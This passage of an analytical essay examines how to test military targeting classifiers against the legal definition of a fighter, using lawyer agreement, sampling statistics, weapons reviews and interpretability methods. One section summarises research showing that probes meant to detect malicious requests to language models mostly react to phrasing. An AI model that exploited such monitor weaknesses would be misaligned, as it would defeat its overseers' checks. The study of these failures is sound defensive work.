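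The results were weaker on a larger set of 1,000 posts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement among two laypeople and a lawyer ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 for the two main elements, but from 0.33 to 0.43 for whether a post was punishable. The verdict followed automatically from the elements, so the lower figure must come from disagreements about the elements adding up, although Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. Direct participation in hostilities has three elements, so if two lawyers agree on each of them in 90 per cent of files, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all three in only 73 per cent.

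An everyday category can be much wider than a legal one. The same dataset also included 425 tweets that an earlier project had classed as abusive or insulting, and only 0.9 per cent of them met the legal definition.

For a flagged militant, lawyers would need to answer at least these questions:

- Do the phone and the other records belong to this person?
- Does he belong to the group's fighting wing, and not just to its government?
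- What lasting task does he have there, and is it a combat task?
- Did he still have it on the date of the flag?

Each question needs a third possible answer, "the file does not show this." For a civilian who only takes part in particular attacks, the lawyers would instead record the act, the harm, the causal link between them, and the act's purpose and date. They should have the rule in front of them throughout, because Balagopalan and colleagues found that people who only describe features report more violations than people who apply a rule. They should not see the tool's score. The set of files should also include people the tool did not flag, so that the lawyers cannot assume everyone in it is already a suspect.

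### How often do lawyers agree?

The scale that Zufall and colleagues used is called Cohen's kappa. If two people give the same answer in a share a of cases, and would do so by chance in a share c, then

kappa = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose two lawyers read the same 100 files and each identifies ten fighters, but only five men are on both lists. The lawyers agree on 90 files, made up of the five shared fighters and 85 others. If each had picked ten files at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Even with 90 per cent agreement, each lawyer classes as civilians half of the men the other would approve as targets.

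In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), three people with training in criminal law, criminology or European law judged whether 100 hateful posts were prosecutable under British, Italian and Greek law. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.43 for British law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.19 for Greek law. Under British law, all three considered 8 of the posts prosecutable, while at least one considered 41 prosecutable.

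Better instructions might have prevented some of the disagreement. One post called for deporting "them all" and added a hashtag about building a wall. Two annotators did not think the wording necessarily reflected a racial motive. The third considered the political climate and the wall on the Mexican border, and judged the post prosecutable. The annotators had no rule about whether such background counted. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), agreement among people classifying passages of court opinions rose after the researchers gave them a chart of guided questions. According to *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), studies of legal texts often use a single annotator or don't report how well their annotators agreed.

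These figures may not apply to military lawyers. A file on a suspected fighter leaves out much more than a post does, which should make agreement harder. But lawyers who share a manual and a chain of command may interpret the law more consistently. An army would have to measure how often its own lawyers agree as part of the test.

Disagreement between lawyers limits how exact the test can be. Suppose every file has a right answer and each lawyer independently gets 10 per cent of them wrong. Two lawyers would then disagree on 18 per cent of the files (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A perfect classifier would appear wrong on 10 per cent of files if the army checked it against one lawyer, and on 2.8 per cent (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) if the army checked it against the majority of three.

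A majority vote corrects only mistakes that reviewers make independently. If two of the three reviewers think cooks are targetable, they will outvote the third every time, so the army has to settle that question beforehand. Other splits reflect real doubt about a man's status, which the law resolves by treating him as a civilian. The army should therefore report two results, one that follows the majority and one that counts the man as a civilian whenever the reviewers disagree.

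### Cases that differ in one element

A random sample of flags may contain few of the cases that best distinguish the legal definition from its proxies. Testers can find such cases by pairing people who differ in only one legal element, such as a fighter and a medic from the same unit, a current member and a former one, or a man who drives ammunition to a firing position and one who drives it to a distant port.

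Suppose the army finds 200 pairs of fighters and medics who live and travel together:

| What the tool flags | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 150 |
| Only the fighter | 22 |
| Only the medic | 8 |
| Neither | 20 |

The tool has mostly learned to identify who travels with the unit. It flags 172 of the 200 fighters (86 per cent), but also 158 of the 200 medics (79 per cent). It flags fighters slightly more often, and with these numbers the difference is unlikely to be chance.

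Comparing pairs of present and former members would reveal another fault, which is that a man's score may stay high long after he has left the group and become a civilian. If the features summarise three years of calls, a man who left a year ago still has two years of records from his time as a fighter.

Testers should also compare pairs of people with the same legal position but different records, such as two ministry drivers who differ only in how often their handsets broke. They can create these pairs by editing a profile, as long as the result could belong to a real person. For medics, they need real people's records, because nobody knows in advance how a medic's records differ from a fighter's.

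### What 300 checked flags can show

Suppose the staff who reviewed Lavender's selections checked 300 people and found that 270 (90 per cent) had been selected correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which accounts only for random sampling error, runs from about 86 to 93 per cent. If all 37,000 potential targets had come from the same settings as the sample, between about 2,600 and 5,100 of them would have been errors.

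Lawyers who examined the same 300 flags element by element might reach a different result:

| What the lawyers find | Flags | Check for affiliation | Legal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting combat role at the date of the flag | 216 | Right | Right |
| Only a civilian job in the group's government | 54 | Right | Wrong |
| Former fighter | 8 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Records belong to someone else | 10 | Wrong | Wrong |
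| The file does not show a role | 12 | Wrong | Not established |

Only 72 per cent of these flags meet the legal definition, or 76 per cent if all 12 unclear cases turned out to be fighters. Both figures are well below the interval of 86 to 93 per cent, which accounts for sampling error but not for a check that used the wrong question. Checking about 3,500 files would narrow the interval to one percentage point on either side, but the flags on the 54 civilians would still be marked as correct.

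Unlike a single error rate, the breakdown also shows what to fix. The 54 civilians suggest that the training labels are too broad. The eight former fighters suggest that the records are too old, and the ten mistaken identities suggest that the agency cannot reliably tell who is using a phone.

If lawyers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen flags, the true error rate could still be almost 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. On a list of 37,000 names, that is about 370 people wrongly flagged.

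Results for smaller groups are much less certain. If 15 of the 300 people had recently fled their homes and lawyers rejected the flags on three of them, the error rate for displaced people would be 20 per cent, with an interval from 7 to 45 per cent. To narrow that interval, the army would have to check extra flags from that group, then give those flags less weight when calculating the overall rate.

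The number of fighters the tool misses is even harder to estimate. In the invented territory of a million adults, the classifier flags 24,000 of the 30,000 fighters and misses 6,000, who are among the 966,300 unflagged people. A random sample of 300 unflagged people would contain about two fighters. Finding two would be consistent with about 1,800 to 23,200 missed fighters, and so with a hit rate between 51 and 93 per cent.

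### What blocks the test

If three lawyers each spent two hours on every one of 300 files, the review would take 1,800 hours, which is feasible for a large army. Getting the evidence is a bigger obstacle. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes what nobody can observe from what people could measure but don't because of practical barriers. An army may never learn why a man joined a chat group, but it could often find out whether he carried ammunition last week. Once it has killed him, it can no longer question him or watch what he does next.

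The best time to check the flags is before any attack. An army could draw 300 names at random from its list and investigate those people thoroughly before acting on any of them. This might protect some real fighters for a while, but 300 names are less than 1 per cent of a list of 37,000.

Lawyers can also agree with one another and be wrong, because they judge only what is in a person's file. If an analyst never recorded that a man drives for the ministry of public works, three careful lawyers may all misread his trips. An army could test for this by gathering new evidence, such as surveillance footage or witness accounts, on some of the sampled people and counting how often it overturns the lawyers' answers.

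Armies normally investigate only the people they have flagged, so they have no outcome data on anyone else. Coston notes the same gap in the COMPAS data, which contain outcomes only for defendants who were released, although the score is meant for all defendants. Investigating a random sample of unflagged people would fill the gap, but it would mean spying on people the army has no evidence against. SIPRI reports a similar trade-off in training data, since a more representative dataset may require more surveillance of the local population.

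Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. SIPRI mentions companies that keep their data confidential, and experts who doubt that anyone can adequately audit systems based on machine learning. The auditing problem is less serious here, because lawyers need only the flags and the evidence about each person, and do not have to understand how the model works. Reviewers with security clearance could run the test. Without revealing a source, an army could then publish the definition they used, how they drew the sample, how well they agreed and what they found.

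Repeating the check every month would catch large changes. If precision fell from 90 to 72 per cent, two samples of 300 would almost certainly reveal it, but a fall from 90 to 87 per cent could easily be due to chance. Each round should include some files from earlier rounds, without telling the lawyers which ones. If they called a man a civilian in March and later call him a fighter on the same evidence, their standard has changed. A check of flags alone would still miss fighters who had learned to avoid being flagged.

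### Who has to run the test?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I comes closest to a duty to test the flags. It requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but not to publish their findings. Israel and the United States have not joined, although the US Defense Department reviews new weapons under its own policy.

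A missile that chooses its own targets is clearly a weapon, but Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that it is less clear whether the article covers software that gives an analyst a name. They report the ICRC's view that a decision-support tool needs a review if it is built into a weapon platform, which makes it a "means" of warfare, or if it influences how weapons are used, which makes it a "method". They write that states and experts have not yet dealt with the question systematically.

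On the ICRC's view, a tool that fills a list for air strikes would need a review under Article 36. A government could reply that the tool is a source of intelligence, like a map or an informant, and that maps are not reviewed. This reply is reasonable for a search tool whose results analysts investigate from the beginning. It is much weaker if a flag is enough to put someone on the strike list, because the software then helps select the target.

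SIPRI suggests that weapons reviews could check whether training data represent the place where an army will use a system, and test its outputs for discrimination between demographic groups. Those checks would not detect a tool that wrongly flags civil defence workers at the same rate in every group. A review would also need lawyers to compare the tool's flags with the legal definition.

Some government representatives told SIPRI they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but SIPRI could not tell how many states share that position. A state that considers Article 36 inapplicable must still do everything feasible to verify each target. According to SIPRI, the duty to take precautions arguably covers the system's design, and a negligent failure may be enough to breach it. A commander who relies on a tool that nobody has tested against the law cannot know how much verification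 is still needed.

A review before purchase would also have to specify how the army may use the tool. Suppose reviewers approve a tool that flags people who score above 0.9, on the condition that an analyst investigates everyone it flags. If a commander later lowers the threshold to 0.8 and drops the investigation, the army has adopted a method of warfare that nobody has reviewed, even though the software is the same.

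## Can inspecting the model show which concept it learned?

Checking flags against the law shows how often a classifier is wrong, but a developer who wants to repair it also has to know what it relies on. Suppose an army tests two classifiers on a file of 1,000 fighters and 1,000 civilians. The acts model flags anyone with a hostile act on record, which covers 850 of the fighters and, because of mistaken sightings, 50 of the civilians. The phones model flags anyone who changed phones at least three times in the past year, which also covers 850 fighters and 50 civilians. Both models classify 1,800 of the 2,000 people correctly, with the same hit rate and false alarm rate, so a developer can't tell them apart by counting errors on this file.

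A reviewer could just read rules this simple. A working classifier may instead contain a thousand decision trees or millions of weights, so researchers have developed indirect methods of inspection. Nobody appears to have published such an inspection of a threat classifier that an armed force uses, so the evidence on how well the methods work comes from classifiers of court cases, photographs, text and radar images.

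### Shuffling and removing features

Permutation importance measures how much worse a trained model performs when a reviewer shuffles one column of its data. For example, she shuffles the column of phone changes, so that each person receives somebody else's count, and scores everyone again. Since 45 per cent of the people in the file have at least three changes, the phones model now flags about 45 per cent of fighters and about the same share of civilians.

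| Column shuffled | Accuracy of the acts model | Accuracy of the phones model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Phone changes | 90% | 50% |
| Hostile acts | 50% | 90% |

This separates the two models completely, but only because the columns are distinct. Suppose the file also counts new SIM cards, and everyone changes SIM cards exactly as often as phones. A model that flags people with three changes of either kind then makes the same decisions as the phones model. If the reviewer shuffles only the phone column, the SIM column still identifies most of the same people, and accuracy falls to 72 per cent instead of 50.

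Shuffling also creates people who could not exist, such as a man with six new phones and no new SIM card. The reviewer can avoid this by shuffling phone changes only among people with the same number of new SIM cards. But then the shuffle changes nothing, so phone changes seem to have no importance. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes this tendency to underestimate the importance of correlated features.

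She could instead delete the phone column and train a new model, which would use the SIM cards and still be 90 per cent accurate. If she deleted both columns, the new model would use the hostile acts and be just as accurate. Retraining shows what a model could do without a feature, which may differ from how the existing model uses it. To learn how the existing model uses the phone and SIM columns, she has to shuffle them together and run the model on the result, so she has to know already that the two are related.

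SHAP, a popular alternative, divides each person's score among his features according to how much each changes it, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. In the logistic regression that scored the ministry driver, each phone change adds 0.6 points. If the average person changes phones once a year and the features are independent, SHAP credits the driver's four changes with 0.6 × (4 − 1), or 1.8 points.

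Correlated features also make it harder to tell by inspection which concept a model learned. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable when developers retrain it, and complete, meaning without ties. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on phones, and another run may produce one that relies more on SIM cards. A faithful ranking has to put phones first for one model and SIM cards first for the other, so it can't be stable unless it declares a tie. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent.

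They recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 models and accepting ties. This makes sense for studying a training method. But an army that has fielded one model needs to know what that model does. A faithful ranking of its features is useful even if retraining would change the ranking, though the army must repeat the inspection after every retraining.

### When the giveaway is enough but not needed

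An experiment on court decisions also shows the difference between what a model could use and what it does use. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained models to predict whether employees won claims in British employment tribunals. The models read short summaries of the facts, but these came from judgments written after the outcome was known, and some phrases revealed it, such as "claimant failed to". A language model picked out 200 phrases that probably revealed the outcome from the 5,000 three-word phrases that the researchers' best simple model used. The scores below average the simple model's performance on wins, losses and other outcomes, and a perfect score is 100.

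| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with all phrases | 62.3 |
| Trained only on the giveaways | 56.1 |
| Trained on all phrases, tested without the giveaways | 60.9 |
| Trained and tested without the giveaways | 61.6 |

The giveaways alone are nearly enough for the full score, yet removing them lowers the original model's score by only 1.4 points. Watson and colleagues conclude that models can still extract a legal signal without the giveaways. That is harder to accept, because it assumes that the list caught them all. When a law professor and a doctoral student classified a sample of 30 phrases, they agreed with each other on 73 per cent, and the professor agreed with the language model on only 53 per cent. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which seems to describe a type of wage claim and which a lawyer might consider relevant. Reviewers of a targeting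 tool would face similar disputes over which features are legally irrelevant.

### Recognising vehicles without seeing them

The closest public experiment to a military classifier uses radar images of vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested whether a network could still name a vehicle that had been blanked out of the image. On a standard set of images of ten military vehicles, a network trained on whole images was right 99.1 per cent of the time. One trained on images with the vehicle removed, leaving only a thin frame of ground, was right 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A network that saw the vehicle without most of its surroundings was right 98.5 per cent of the time.

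As in the employment cases, these networks were retrained, so the 73.3 per cent shows that the background could serve as a shortcut, but not how much the original network used it. In earlier work cited by Shaya, Belloni and colleagues blanked out parts of the images given to an already trained network. Its accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 33 per cent without the background and to 27 per cent without the vehicle. The network evidently used both, although some of the drop may have occurred because it had not been trained on partly blank images.

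Testing a model in new surroundings gives stronger evidence. Shaya also trained networks on 40 types of civilian vehicle in simple surroundings and tested them in woodland, in a city and around a factory. The network given whole images was right 22.8 per cent of the time, compared with 30.8 per cent for one given only the vehicles, so the background had become misleading. An army could run a similar test by comparing a classifier's performance in two districts where fighters behave alike but civilians' phone habits differ.

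### Changing one entry in a profile

To explain a single flag, a reviewer can change one entry in the person's profile and score him again. If she sets only the driver's phone changes to zero, his total falls from 1.5 to −0.9 and his score from 0.82 to 0.29. She can then tell that the model relies on phone changes in his case, without knowing whether he is a fighter.

Changing one entry in a profile may mean changing others. If a man had kept the same phone all year, his recorded contacts might also have been different, because each new phone may have come from someone else. The reviewer has to decide which entries would change together, and a careless edit can produce a profile that the model has never learned to score.

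Text classifiers have the same problem, and *UNMASK* shows one way to manage it. The classifiers in its main experiment decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" occurs unusually often in contradictions, so a classifier may learn to react to the word. A language model proposes such patterns as small computer rules, and the researchers use statistical tests to keep those that correlate with one answer. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction moves. Of ten patterns tested, one classifier relied on nine and another on six. One pattern raised the odds of contradiction about tenfold, yet neither classifier relied on it, so even a strong correlation in the training data doesn't prove that a model uses the pattern.

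In a check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 still had the right answer. But the method can only find patterns that someone can write as a rule, and a rewrite may change more than the pattern. The first limit matters less for phone records, because a pattern such as "three or more phone changes" is already a rule.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All of these tests require a reviewer to suspect a feature before she can remove it. For images, a heat map may help her find such features by colouring the areas that contributed most to the answer. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) illustrates this with a fishing boat seen through a submarine's periscope. The software can't determine whether the boat is military, and the heat map shows that the harpoon on deck makes a military classification more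 likely. The scenario was invented by a defence company and a research institute, and it is an easy case because an officer who can see a harpoon on a fishing boat knows what it is for.

Heat maps did much worse in a controlled test by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in training images and examined several kinds of explanation, including concept activation vectors. The explanations were ineffective at revealing a shortcut the user did not already know about, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to shortcuts the model did not use.

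A newer result is more encouraging. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. An automated search clearly named three of the four, described the other (wind) only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. Four shortcuts are too few to estimate how often the search would succeed, and a suspicious sound is much easier for a person to interpret than a pattern across 200 columns of phone records.

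### Reading a network's intermediate numbers

A neural network converts a profile into layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces a score. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from these activations. To look for a representation of hostile acts, a reviewer runs the profiles of a few hundred people through the network, including some who have committed such acts, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a logistic regression on the activations to separate the two groups, leaving the network unchanged. The probe's weights define a direction in the activations, known as a concept activation vector. She can shift a person's activations in that direction and see whether his score rises.

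The probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrated this with an image network in *Probing the Probes*. For example, they trained a probe to detect horses and collected 50 pictures without a horse that it classified as horses. They then trained a second probe with those pictures as its only examples of "horse". Across 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81 per cent of the time and the probes trained without real examples of the concept were right 74 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A probe for hostile acts that is 80 per cent accurate might therefore be detecting whether people live near the front.

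Some developers use probes as detectors, where the same mistake affects decisions. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that look for malicious requests in a language model's activations. These probes were at least 98 per cent accurate on requests like those in their training data. The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless requests as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the harmless requests, the probes they retested classified at least 82 per cent correctly. The probes had largely learned to detect how requests were phrased rather than whether they were malicious, much as a probe for militants could learn to detect a pattern of phone use.

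Probes may be able to detect legal concepts. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) looked for 26 facts that matter in American trade-secret cases, such as whether a company protected its information. In three small language models, probes almost perfectly separated short passages with each fact from passages without it. But simple counts of words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the probes may have been detecting vocabulary rather than concepts. In the smallest model, the same internal feature was the best single predictor both that a product could be reverse-engineered and that the defendant had reverse-engineered it. A targeting model that similarly blurred the difference between being able to do something and doing it might treat a man who could carry rockets the same as a man who had carried them.

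Even a probe that finds the right property doesn't show that the network uses it. A network that decides by phone changes might carry the record of hostile acts through its early layers and then give it no weight. A probe would find that record easily, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the network decides by hostile acts. To test this, she would have to erase the record from the activations and see whether the scores change, then erase a random direction for comparison. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that when researchers did this with language models, a probe's accuracy was unrelated to how much the property mattered for the task. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that the probe shared with the model changed the model's answers substantially more often than removing the same number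 of features that only the probe used.

### Making the model name its reasons

Developers can also build a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as "carries weapons" and "gives orders", and then calculates its answer from those predictions alone. A reviewer can read the predictions and correct a wrong one, and the answer should change accordingly.

The concepts often carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the model gives "carries weapons" a value of 0.91 for armed men who often change phones and 0.89 for armed men who don't. Both values mean yes, but the final step can learn to treat them differently, so phone changes affect the answer through the "carries weapons" value. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that decides whether a person is male and encodes the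 name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

Leakage can make a model look better. If the true values of the concepts allow at most 80 per cent accuracy and the model reaches 90, the extra ten points must come from other information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by this surplus and warns that human corrections can then lower accuracy, because they overwrite the hidden information.

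Another test shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and trains the model again. This makes the labels meaningless, so a model that predicts from its concepts should do no better than chance. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the new design passed this test, while an existing one leaked strongly because its final step read continuous values. Rounding every concept to yes or no leaves much less room for hidden information. But a low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicted the answer directly from the image.

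### A bottleneck built on the three tests

An army could use the ICRC's tests for direct participation as the model's concepts. The model would predict whether a person's act does enough harm, whether it causes that harm directly and whether it has a belligerent nexus, and would flag the person only if the act passes all three tests.

Cameras and gunshot sensors could provide good evidence of harm and sometimes of causation, but purpose is harder to establish. The ICRC holds that civilians who use necessary and proportionate force to defend themselves against looting or murder by marauding soldiers are not taking part in hostilities. So a man who shoots at soldiers to protect his family may look the same on camera as one who shoots at them on behalf of the armed group. The ICRC wants purpose deduced from "objectively verifiable factors", such as what the soldiers were doing in the house,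 but phone and movement records don't contain that information.

Suppose 100 men have shot at soldiers, 80 of them for the armed group and 20 in defence of their homes. The analysts who label the training examples don't know what the soldiers were doing, so they mark belligerent nexus as present whenever a man has militants among his contacts. Of the 80 men, 60 have such contacts, as do 10 of the 20. A model that learns this rule matches the analysts' labels every time but classifies the purpose of only 70 of the 100 men correctly. For ten men who were defending their homes, it marks harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus as present, and that output reads like a legal finding.

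Rounding the concepts wouldn't help, and the shuffling test might find no leakage, because the decision does go through the concept called "nexus". The fault is in what the concept means. A reviewer could discover this fault by editing the men's contacts and watching the answer change, which would prove that the model was using acquaintance as a substitute for purpose. If the army then deleted the contacts and retrained the model on the same labels, the model might use the men's neighbourhoods instead. The reviewer could find and remove one substitute after another without ever showing that the remaining features amount to purpose.

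The acts model could go wrong in the same way and still pass every inspection. If analysts had entered a hostile act for everyone who shared a chat group with a militant, the model would be flagging people for their associations. Shuffling, editing and probing would still confirm that it relies on the "hostile act" column and not on phone data. A reviewer would discover the error only by checking the evidence behind the entries.
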